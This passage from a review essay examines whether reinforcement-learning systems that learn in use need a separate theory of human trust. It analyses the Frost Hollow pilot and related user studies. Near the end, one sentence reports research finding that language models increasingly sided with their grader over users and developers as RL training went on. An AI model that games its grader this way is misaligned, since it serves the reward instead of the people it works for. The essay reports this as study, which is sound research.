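Brenneis and colleagues would have done better to cite another passage in the meta-analysis, where Hancock and colleagues observe that researchers had hardly studied how trust develops. Software that goes from useless to useful in two minutes is a good subject for such a study, whether or not it uses RL.

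### RL or learning in use

The second premise combines two properties, using RL and learning in use, that can occur separately.

| | Frozen in use | Learns in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A robot arm that practised in simulation | The software in the pilot study |
| Other machine learning | A cable detector trained on labelled photographs | A robot that its owner teaches to recognise new objects |

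Suppose a café has two robot arms, one trained by RL and the other on labelled examples, and both are no longer learning. If each drops one cup in fifty, in the same circumstances and in the same way, the staff have no reason to trust them differently and may not even know which is which. The second premise therefore gives no reason to treat RL systems that are no longer learning as a special case. Brenneis and colleagues more or less accept this when they name continual learning as the feature that warrants investigation. But they also call for research on "RL-based systems as distinct from machine learning systems", which is broader than their reason supports.

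Trust can also change when a robot learns during use without RL. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) had 60 students teach a robot 25 household objects over five sessions. The students showed it each object and typed in a name, so it learned from labelled pictures rather than rewards. One version of its software trained only on the latest session's objects and tended to forget the earlier ones. With this version, the robot found about half of the objects that students asked for in the first session, but only about a quarter in the last three. Trust in this version fell significantly over the sessions. Its failure rate rose during use, which is an example of the changing failure rates that concern Brenneis and colleagues.

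RL systems also differ from one another. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared three software agents on a NASA test in which people handle several tasks at once. One agent followed fixed rules, one used RL, and one used RL with further fine-tuning. People gave the fine-tuned agent higher ratings on positive statements about trust, and found it modestly easier to understand and predict. Treating RL as a single category would hide the difference between the last two agents. The comparison did not include an agent that used another kind of machine learning, which would be needed to support studying trust in RL separately.

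A better reason to single out RL, which the argument does not use, is that many RL systems *explore*, meaning they sometimes try an action that does not look best to learn more about it. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same project, describes software agents that choose at random on 1 or 10 per cent of steps. With three possible actions and a rate of 10 per cent, such an agent departs from its best guess on about 7 per cent of steps (0.1 × 2/3), however much it has learned. A kitchen robot that did this would be unpredictable by design, and people might well trust it less. The pilot could not test this, because the software that helped the human participant only made predictions and did not explore.

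### Whether a different record needs a different theory

People may respond to the successes and failures of a system that learns in use as they would to those of any other system, even if the pattern is unusual. Guo and Yang's counting model accepts any series of successes and failures, including one where the failures come first because the system is still learning. If the model described people correctly, researchers could use experiments on frozen systems to predict trust in learning ones just by putting a different series into the model.

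Brenneis and colleagues could reply that the order of events matters too. A system that improves from 50 to 95 per cent reliability can have the same average as one that declines from 95 to 50, yet a person might trust them very differently. The slalom experiments support this, since the timing of unreliable stretches affected trust, and the counting model is slow to respond when a robot changes. But the experimenters changed the slalom robot's reliability on a schedule, without any learning, and still found an effect of timing. A scripted machine can therefore stand in for a learning one if people respond only to what a machine does.

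In the pilot, the participant's actions had no effect on what the software learned, so an experimenter could easily have recorded all the software's cues from one trial and played them back to a second person, with the same events at the same times. The second person would have received the same help from a machine that learned nothing.

People might still respond differently if they believed that the machine was learning. They could attribute its early failures to inexperience rather than to a defect, and so forgive them sooner. They could also be too optimistic about it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that people who give an RL agent feedback may assume that the resulting update improved it, although updates can leave its behaviour unchanged or make it worse. To test the effect of such beliefs, the experimenter in the playback experiment could tell half the participants that the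 machine was learning and the other half that it was not.

Scripted behaviour is a poorer substitute for real learning when a system learns from its user. The students in Ayub and colleagues' study decided what to call each object and how many pictures to save, so they helped to produce the performance they were judging. A student whose robot confused two cups might reasonably blame herself for showing it too few pictures, but a student shown a replay of the same mistakes would have no reason to. This is a strong case for studying people with systems that really learn, but it applies as much to systems that learn from labelled pictures as to those that learn from rewards.

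The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Brenneis and colleagues draw. Studies that measure trust once, after a session with a system of constant ability, cannot show how trust changes while a system learns. Researchers need repeated measurements, records that change over time and, for some questions, a system that learns from its user.

### The Frost Hollow

The pilot takes place in virtual reality, where the player stands in a snowy forest clearing called the Frost Hollow, with a warm circle 33 centimetres across in the middle. Standing in the circle fills a heat gauge in 26.7 seconds, and the player can then raise a hand controller overhead to exchange the heat for a point. Occasionally, a cold wind blows for four seconds. It empties a full gauge in a fifth of a second if the player is within a metre of the centre, so the player has to step away before the wind starts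 and return afterwards.

Timing matters because the gauge fills slowly. At the basic setting, a gust starts every 20 seconds, with 16 calm seconds between gusts. Two calm spells give 32 seconds, 5.3 more than it takes to fill the gauge, and walking in and out of the circle uses nearly 4 of those spare seconds. A player who leaves one second too early each time will need a third calm spell to earn the point.

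Pilarski and colleagues made it hard for the player to keep count. Birds called at irregular moments, a background sound of wind rose and fell every seven seconds, and the player could see the gauge only when it was almost full. The real wind came at fixed, drifting or random intervals. In the drifting condition, each calm spell was up to two seconds longer or shorter than the last. In the random condition, each one lasted between 12 and 22 seconds regardless of the one before.

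In two-thirds of the trials, a software agent helped by making the right-hand controller vibrate when it predicted that the wind was close.

### How the software predicts the wind

In RL, a *value function* estimates how much reward a system can expect from its current situation, giving less weight to rewards further in the future. A *general value function* (GVF) does the same for any signal. In the pilot, the signal *C* is 1 while the wind blows and 0 otherwise. The value at time *t* is the expected total of

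*C*ₜ₊₁ + γ*C*ₜ₊₂ + γ²*C*ₜ₊₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the further ahead the prediction looks. The software is therefore RL in its method, but it neither receives a reward nor tries to obtain one.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the signal will be 1 at a single step, *k* steps away, and 0 at every other step. The value is then 0.9^(*k* − 1).

| Steps until the signal | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
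|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If the agent gives its cue whenever the value is above 0.5, the cue starts seven steps ahead. Brenneis and colleagues call this arrangement *Pavlovian control* because the agent learns to predict the wind but its response to the prediction is fixed, as when Pavlov's dogs salivated at a sound that came before food.

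It has to learn the values from experience. The agent divides the time since the last gust into slots and stores a number, or weight, for each one. The weight of the current slot is its current prediction, *V*, and all the weights start at zero. At each step it calculates an error,

δ = *C*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ.

The error δ compares the old prediction with what happened next plus the new prediction. The agent then adds αδ*e* to each weight, where α is the learning rate and *e* is a record of how recently that weight's slot was active. This record is multiplied by γλ at each step, so when λ is close to 1, an error changes the weights of many earlier slots as well as the latest one. RL researchers call this rule TD(λ), where TD stands for temporal difference.

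Suppose that in the simple example the signal recurs after the same long gap each time, with one slot per step, α = 0.1 and λ = 1. After *n* signals, each value has reached 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ of its final level. The agent gives no cue until it has experienced seven signals, and then gives only one step of warning. It gives three steps after 10 signals, five after 14 and the full seven after 27. Someone who has learned that she must run as soon as she feels the cue will soon find that she has time to walk. As the agent becomes more reliable, she has to keep revising how she interprets its cue.

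In the pilot, γ and λ were both 0.99 and the cue started when the prediction rose above 10. *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making* (Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the project, gives the step length as 8 milliseconds. A four-second gust therefore lasts 500 steps. A perfect prediction would be about 99 just before the gust began, and would have passed 10 about 1.8 seconds earlier.

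The two agents compared differed only in how they divided up time. The *bit cascade* used 40 slots of half a second each, while the *tile-coded trace* used 40 slots that started very short and grew longer. The tile-coded trace learned faster because its last slot starts about 14.7 seconds after a gust ends and continues through the next one. At the basic setting, that slot covers the final 1.3 calm seconds and the whole gust, so whatever the agent learns during one gust immediately raises its prediction just before the next. The bit cascade has a separate slot for the last calm half-second. When gusts come at a fixed interval, that slot is never active while the wind is blowing, so its weight rises only indirectly. The bit cascade's shorter slots do make its predictions more accurate in the end.

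### Ninety trials with one player

COVID-19 restrictions kept the team from recruiting outsiders, so the only participant was a 40-year-old male team member. He completed ten sessions of nine five-minute trials. Each session included every combination of the three wind conditions with the fast learner, the slow learner or no agent. The agents' weights were reset to zero before each trial, so he started with an untrained agent 60 times.

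The team randomised the order of the trials and hid it from him, and other members analysed the results. But he could probably tell when he had no agent, and he already knew how both agents worked.

The table shows which differences were statistically significant.

| Wind | Points | Time spent in the wind | Heat gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Less with either agent than with no agent | None |
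| Drifting | None | None | Less with the fast learner than with the slow one |
| Random | None | Less with the fast learner than with the slow one or no agent | Less with the fast learner than with the slow one or no agent |

Brenneis and colleagues ran an overall test for each of the nine cells, and four were significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in every two such sets of nine. Three of the four would pass a strict correction for nine tests, with *p* values of 0.0009, 0.0012 and 0.0033 against a threshold of 0.0056. The agents therefore very probably did affect this man's performance. But the sample was his ten sessions, so the tests don't measure how much other people would differ from him.

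The lack of a difference in points is less informative. A five-minute trial has about 15 gusts at the basic setting, and each point takes at least two calm spells, so he could earn only about seven points. Slightly better timing often would not have earned him another.

With the wind at fixed intervals, the fast learner gave reliably useful cues after the second gust, but the slow learner needed six or seven gusts. At 20 seconds per gust, that is more than two minutes into a five-minute trial. Pilarski and colleagues counted a cue as useful if it came at least 0.89 seconds before the wind, which leaves no time to react. They also give the man's average walking speed as 0.89 metres per second, at which he would need about 1.1 seconds to walk a metre. Some of the cues they counted as useful may therefore have come too late.

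He nearly always waited for the fast learner's cue before leaving the circle, but he often left before the slow learner's. He stayed after a cue 14 times to collect a point before the wind arrived, 13 of them with the fast learner. His notes call this "racing the pulse", and Brenneis and colleagues suggest that it reflects intense trust.

His notes say that he trusted an agent quickly "when it learned fast", and that trust let his mind wander. Some of the other notes that Pilarski and colleagues quote suggest that he began to rely on the agents before he trusted them. He thought he stopped counting "earlier than I strategically should". Sometimes he realised in a slight panic that he had forgotten to count, but then the cue came and he was fine. After an early session he wrote, "Another 8 sessions of this? Sigh." Counting was tiring and the task was dull, and a bored person may hand a job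 to a machine just to be rid of it.

He also checked his counting against cues that came too late to act on. This may be why, when the intervals were fixed, he spent less time in the wind with the slow learner than with no agent, even though he usually left before its cue.

### Why the pilot cannot settle the question

The team did not measure trust directly. The man wrote his notes after each session rather than each trial, so nobody can match most of his remarks to a particular agent. His behaviour is hard to interpret because the fast learner also gave longer warnings. The team chose settings so that both agents would eventually give about the same notice, but the fast learner gave more than he needed.

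Suppose he ignored both agents and always left two seconds before he expected the wind. If the fast learner's cue came three seconds before the wind and the slow learner's came one second before, he would seem to have waited for the fast learner's cue and disregarded the slow learner's. Longer warnings also gave him more time to leave before the wind arrived. They could explain why he gained less heat and spent less time in the wind with the fast learner when the intervals were random, since leaving at an earlier cue reduces both.

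Brenneis and colleagues recognise that the timing of the participant's exits is not enough to show how he used the cues, and that racing may not be a fair sign of trust. They still suggest that, if later studies confirm that people trust the fast learner more, fast learning matters more than eventual accuracy for building trust. That is plausible, because an agent that is wrong for two of its five minutes has little time to regain trust. But the two agents differed in learning speed, accuracy and length of warning. An experimenter could isolate the effect of learning speed by delaying the fast learner's cues so that both agents gave the same length of warning once they had learned.

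The pilot also had no pre-trained agent for comparison, which the team says a future study will need. Without one, nobody can tell whether the man would have behaved differently with an agent that performed well from the start and did not change.

A pre-trained agent would help to show whether learning during use matters, but testing whether RL itself matters would require a third agent that learns during use without RL. This could be a simple program that averages the lengths of the calm spells so far and gives its cue shortly before the next gust is due. If the experimenter matched its cues to those of an RL agent and people trusted the two equally, there would be little reason to treat RL separately. A study with hundreds of participants could reveal a lot about trust in learning systems, but without this comparison it would not test whether RL itself matters.

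An expert's reactions may also be unusual. A newcomer to the game would have to learn how the wind behaves at the same time as the agent did, and might not realise that the agent was learning. She might think its early silence meant it was broken.

### The companion papers

The two companion papers add no human participants. Butcher and colleagues summarise the same man's trials and write that he relied more on the fast learner, a firmer claim than Brenneis and colleagues thought the timing data could support.

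The new material in Pilarski and colleagues' paper is mostly about software players. These used RL to learn a simplified game with seven positions in a row, while a second program warned them about the wind. In the main version of the game, they earned nothing without these warnings. They did at least as well with the slow learner's equal slots as with the fast learner's lengthening slots, whereas the man seemed to get more from the fast learner. Pilarski and colleagues take this as a sign that the best way to represent time depends on the abilities of whoever receives the warnings.

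The difference could also come from how long each partnership lasted. The software played 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the comparison uses only the last 1,000 episodes. The warning program needed fewer than 500 steps to learn a regular wind, so a slow start hardly affected the result. It mattered more for the man, whose agents started again every five minutes. If he had kept the same agent for all ten sessions, he might have preferred the more accurate one.

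For a larger study, Pilarski and colleagues propose giving people an optional second task that demands their attention while they gather heat. People could do it only by leaving the timing to the agent, so the researchers would use the time spent on it to track changes in trust during a trial. Strictly, this would measure reliance rather than trust, because someone as bored as the first participant might take up the second task whatever he thought of the agent. The researchers would therefore also have to ask participants what they thought of it.

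## Other studies of people working with learning systems

Researchers have studied many more people working with learning systems than the one participant in the pilot. Few of these studies measure trust, and those that do are hard to find because papers that mention both reinforcement learning and trust are often about something else.

Some of those papers do not study people's attitudes. In *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026), "trust" is a score that sets how much weight a training program gives its own simulated experience. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to make reinforcement learning trustworthy, meaning robust, safe and able to cope with new situations.

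Other papers use RL to adapt a robot to a person and so gain their trust. In *Fast Adaptation with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Trust Modelling in Human-Robot Interaction* (Gao, Sibirtseva and colleagues, 2019), people tried to escape from a virtual maze with help from Pepper, a humanoid robot. At three points in each run, the robot chose one of four things to say, such as which of four keys to offer. Participants had fixed instructions, for example that they needed the second key, so the robot could learn over 12 runs what to offer them. The robot learned from scratch with a standard algorithm for one group, while for the other it had already been trained in simulation and could adapt faster. People rated the pre-trained robot as more trustworthy.

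Both algorithms learn by trial and error from feedback, so this experiment, like the pilot, compares a fast RL learner with a slow one. It is better evidence than the pilot because people rated their trust after each of four sessions. But the robot's replies depended on its confidence in its choice. At low confidence it might say "I do not believe it but fine", and at high confidence "Awesome, I knew you would say so." The slow learner would have given rude replies for longer, which could explain the difference in trust.

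This is probably the 24-person experiment that McKenna and colleagues removed from their meta-analysis as an outlier. If so, both robots learned, and people trusted the faster learner more.

### Robots that people teach

In *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022) proposed a study that includes the two comparisons missing from the pilot, a robot that is capable from the start and one that learns without RL. A care robot would acquire its skills in one of four ways: by downloading them, by RL on its own, by RL with a person rating its actions, or by copying movements after a person guided its arm through them.

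In *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues later reported that people saw the robot as less humanlike when its learning method involved them more. People also viewed a robot in the room more favourably than one they saw remotely. The main findings they list do not include an effect of learning method on trust. Such an effect would be hard to interpret because the methods differ in how much work they give the person, from none to moving the robot's arm by hand.

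Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, tested whether teaching a robot increases trust in it and concluded that it does, even when the robot learns imperfectly. Teaching may improve calibration, because teachers see which parts of a task the robot does badly and may learn when to trust it. But teachers may also trust the robot more just because they have grown fond of it after working hard to teach it, which would not improve calibration.

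*Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users* reports that people tended to prefer a robot that learned and rated its capabilities higher, even if it did worse at the task. This is evidence against the assumption in Guo and Yang's counting model that only a robot's record matters. A possible explanation is that the learning robot saved people effort. The ratings concerned capability rather than trust, but if trust followed them, people would overtrust the learning robot.

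A robot can get this credit even without learning anything. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020), people taught simulated robots that had no learning algorithm. Their average rating of how well a robot could learn was 2.10 when it showed no engagement with the lesson and 5.63 when it showed the most. Judging from the reported statistics, about 48 people took part, and each rated every version. An experimenter could therefore change whether people believe a machine is learning, as the playback experiment on the Frost Hollow would require. An owner who wrongly believes a home robot is learning could keep waiting for it to improve.

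Aliasghari and colleagues studied how a trainee robot's errors affect its teacher's trust. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Gietl (2025) ran an experiment with 24 people that varied both how well a robot performed before anyone taught it and how many demonstrations it needed to learn a task. Separating these two factors is useful because a robot that starts badly and learns fast could reach the same success rate as one that starts well and learns slowly. Gietl measured how people perceived the robot and themselves, and how willing they were to go on teaching.

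Some studies of robot training collect data that would also suit research on trust. In *MILE* (2025), ten people could take over from a robot whenever they liked. The researchers fine-tuned the robot's software on these interventions, showed people the new version and asked about its performance and their satisfaction. Takeovers are also a common measure of reliance, so if the researchers had asked about trust after each update, they could have compared how trust and reliance changed as the robot improved.

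### Predicting and judging a trained agent

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose what to do in each situation. Many studies of people and RL agents use policies that have finished training, and test whether people can predict what an agent will do or tell a good agent from a bad one.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues showed 120 people recorded clips of an RL agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. One group saw only the clips. The other three could also ask why the agent had or had not taken a particular action, and received one of three types of explanation. Everyone then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, with two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

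| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| The game variables that mattered | 8.97 |
| Causes and effects, in detail | 10.20 |
| Causes and effects, simplified | 10.90 |

People who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. People made significantly better predictions with the simplified causal explanation than with no explanation, but it did not significantly increase their confidence in the agent or how predictable, reliable or safe they thought it was.

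This experiment comes closer to isolating predictability than the work on robot motion does. Everyone watched the same agent, so its failure rate was the same, and only people's ability to foresee its actions differed. The result suggests that people can predict an agent better without trusting it more. But with about 30 people in each group, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least 0.7 standard deviations. Madumal and colleagues also suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case people who understood it better had no reason to trust it more.

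Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tried to help people judge a policy by showing them the moments when its choice matters most. Many RL systems estimate the value of each possible action. A state is *critical* if

value of the best action − average value of all actions

is above some threshold. Suppose a robot vacuum can turn left, go straight on or turn right. In the middle of a room, it values these actions at 10, 9 and 8, so the best is only 1 above the average. At the top of the stairs, it values them at 10, −20 and 4. The average is −2, and the best action is 12 above it. With a threshold of 5, only the stairs are critical.

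Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car on a motorway. One trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 time steps. The other trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed once every 640 time steps, and failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw both policies in ten critical states each, in random states, or in a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

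People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the less trained policy than from the better one. People who had seen random states or the one-minute drive made no such distinction. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The two policies had similar crash rates, so people could have learned little from an overall failure rate about which one to supervise more closely.

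The critical states also made people less likely to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, but the trust was not always deserved, because the less trained policy failed in at least two of the seven critical situations that people judged.

In a separate study with the video game Pong, 72 people saw either a win rate or a set of critical states assembled by hand. Seeing the policy make a wrong move sharply lowered trust. Leaving out a critical state, to indicate that the policy did not treat it as critical, had no significant effect on trust ratings. A passenger may therefore notice a clip of a car driving through a red light but not notice that no clip shows a red light.

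*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) cites Huang and colleagues for the claim that policy summaries facilitate trust, though their evidence is stronger for decisions to take control than for trust. Later studies have mostly tested how well people understand policies. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), summaries helped people answer questions about how several reinforcement learning agents coordinated their tasks. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes lessons in which people watch a robot's behaviour and then predict what it will do in a new environment.

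Another approach is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), people compared two agents playing the video game Breakout. One had learned to rely on extra dots that gave it hints, so it would probably have played badly without them. After seeing the maps, 58 per cent picked the other agent as more robust, and many said they had changed their minds because of the dots. However, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) questions whether such maps explain an RL agent's behaviour, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that they fell short in a later user study.

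### When the agent changes

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat studied how people judge a new version of an agent. Their 280 participants watched an RL agent collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava, and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds, most participants could accept or reject an updated agent. The program switched to whichever of several pre-trained policies best matched their corrections, rather than training the agent on them.

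People saw the old and new versions side by side on the board they had just corrected, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group received every update automatically, without a demonstration.

People who saw an update on the familiar board rejected it only 42 per cent of the time when it made the agent worse overall, although the researchers had warned everyone that updates could do harm. People who saw the board with the largest difference rejected 73 per cent of harmful updates. The familiar board was misleading because the program had chosen each update partly to fit the corrections made there. In the group that received updates automatically, 74 per cent of updates improved the agent's score on the familiar board, but only 65 per cent improved its average score over all boards.

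At the end, participants could play a round for a bonus themselves or let the agent play. This measures reliance, although Solomon and colleagues call it trust. People who had seen the largest differences delegated most often, but the increase was slight and significant only compared with the random boards. More importantly, this was the only group in which people who delegated had better agents than people who did not, so their reliance was better calibrated.

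These results matter for robots because owners are more likely to receive occasional updates than to watch their robots learn continually. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) still described the usual research system as one built around a frozen policy, with a language model deciding when to use it. This suggests that learning during use remains unusual even in research, though the description is not based on a count of robots in homes and factories.

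Their own system, ROBO-COP, does learn in use. It saves the movements that worked, including those from attempts that later failed, and trains its policy to imitate them. It then tries the new policy on the job and keeps it only if it passes a set of checks. In ten simulated tasks, ROBO-COP succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent with a frozen policy and 65.8 per cent with regular updates but no checks. In three tasks with a real robot, success rose from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent.

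ROBO-COP is another system that learns in use without RL, in this case from examples of its own success. Zhang and colleagues did not study anyone's trust in it. Its language model keeps notes on what the policy does badly, and an update can make these notes wrong. ROBO-COP therefore marks them as unverified after each update, so that it can test the policy again. A human supervisor would face the same problem. A porter whose linen robot has just received new software should treat what she knows about how it handles the fire door as unverified until she has checked it again.

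### Advice to power-grid operators

In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) modelled an operator's trust but did not measure it. They organised a competition for software agents that keep an electricity grid running and warn a human operator when they are likely to fail. The 100 participants entered agents and did not act as operators deciding whether to trust one.

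The model represents the operator with an *attention budget*. Each alarm uses 1 point, and the budget recovers by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent can therefore raise three alarms in a row, but over a longer period only about one every 16 hours.

If the grid fails, an alarm counts only if the agent raised it between 10 and 60 minutes earlier. With *m* minutes of warning, it earns

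100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25)

points, or about a third less if it names the wrong part of the grid. A correct alarm 25 minutes ahead is therefore worth 60 points. An agent that avoids failure earns 100, and one that fails without a useful alarm loses 200.

These rules favour agents whose failures an operator can foresee. The hospital's Robot A has this advantage, which could well make an agent more trustworthy. But the rules do not show whether operators would trust the agent or act on its alarms. Marot and colleagues expect irrelevant alarms to damage an operator's relationship with an agent, yet in their model a false alarm uses the same amount of attention as a correct one. A real operator might start ignoring the agent after a few false alarms.

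By contrast, the earlier comparison of software agents on NASA's multitasking test did measure people's trust in RL assistants.

### Which features are special to RL

Reinforcement learning systems may explore, become more or less competent over time, pursue a reward that doesn't match what people wanted, or fail in unfamiliar situations. Other machine learning systems share many of these features, but researchers have rarely tested how they affect trust.

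| Feature | Shared with other machine learning? | Human evidence on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Partly: some other systems also choose what to try or ask in order to learn | No direct test |
| Changing competence | Yes, if a system learns or receives updates in use | Trust fell as a robot forgot (Ayub and colleagues) and was higher in a faster learner (Gao and colleagues) |
| Pursuing a reward that misses the intent | Partly: other systems also optimise imperfect measures, but need not act to obtain a reward | Indirect: people judged agents with different goals (*Assessing Policy Updates*) |
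| Failing in unfamiliar situations | Yes | Indirect: people decided when to take control (Huang and colleagues) |

Xu and colleagues write that problems with an RL system's observations originate in other machine learning, while problems with its actions are unique to RL. This contrast is reasonable for a program that labels photographs but works less well for robots, because a robot that has learned by imitating people also acts, and its mistakes can put it in situations it has never encountered.

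Robots that learn by imitation can fail badly outside the situations they know. Zhang and colleagues started with a policy trained on a large set of recorded robot movements. On its own, it succeeded in every trial of one simulated task but in at most 8 per cent of trials on six others. In the driving and Breakout experiments, people sometimes recognised weaknesses like these in RL agents. Neither experiment included an agent that had learned by imitation, so the results don't show whether people would judge one differently.

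Competence can also change without any learning, as it did in the slalom experiment. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which people searched with a software partner over 63 trials. The partner's capability was 20, 50 or 100 per cent, and it moved in one of three ways. Varying these separately allows an experimenter to distinguish the effect of a partner's skill from that of its behaviour.

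There is a stronger case for treating RL agents as different when they pursue the wrong reward. Solomon and colleagues trained each of their policies to value the balls and avoid the lava to a different degree, then scored them all by the same rules. Some participants were therefore judging an agent that was good at pursuing something other than what they wanted. The study did not include an agent that failed equally often through lack of skill, so it cannot show whether the reason for failure affects trust. The reason might matter, since Kox and colleagues found that a deliberate risk damaged a partner's reputation for benevolence more than an error did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) found that, as RL training went on, language models increasingly sided with what they believed their grader wanted over what their users or developers wanted,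 but it did not study human trust.

None of these experiments tested the effect of exploration on trust. The timing of an agent's random behaviour may matter as well as its frequency. The software players in the Frost Hollow project took a fixed share of their actions at random, whatever was at stake. Huang and colleagues trained their driving policies with a method that rewards random behaviour but weighs it against any loss in performance, so the policies learned to vary their actions mainly where the choice made little difference. A passenger might not mind a car wandering slightly within its lane on an empty road, but would probably mind it beside a lorry.
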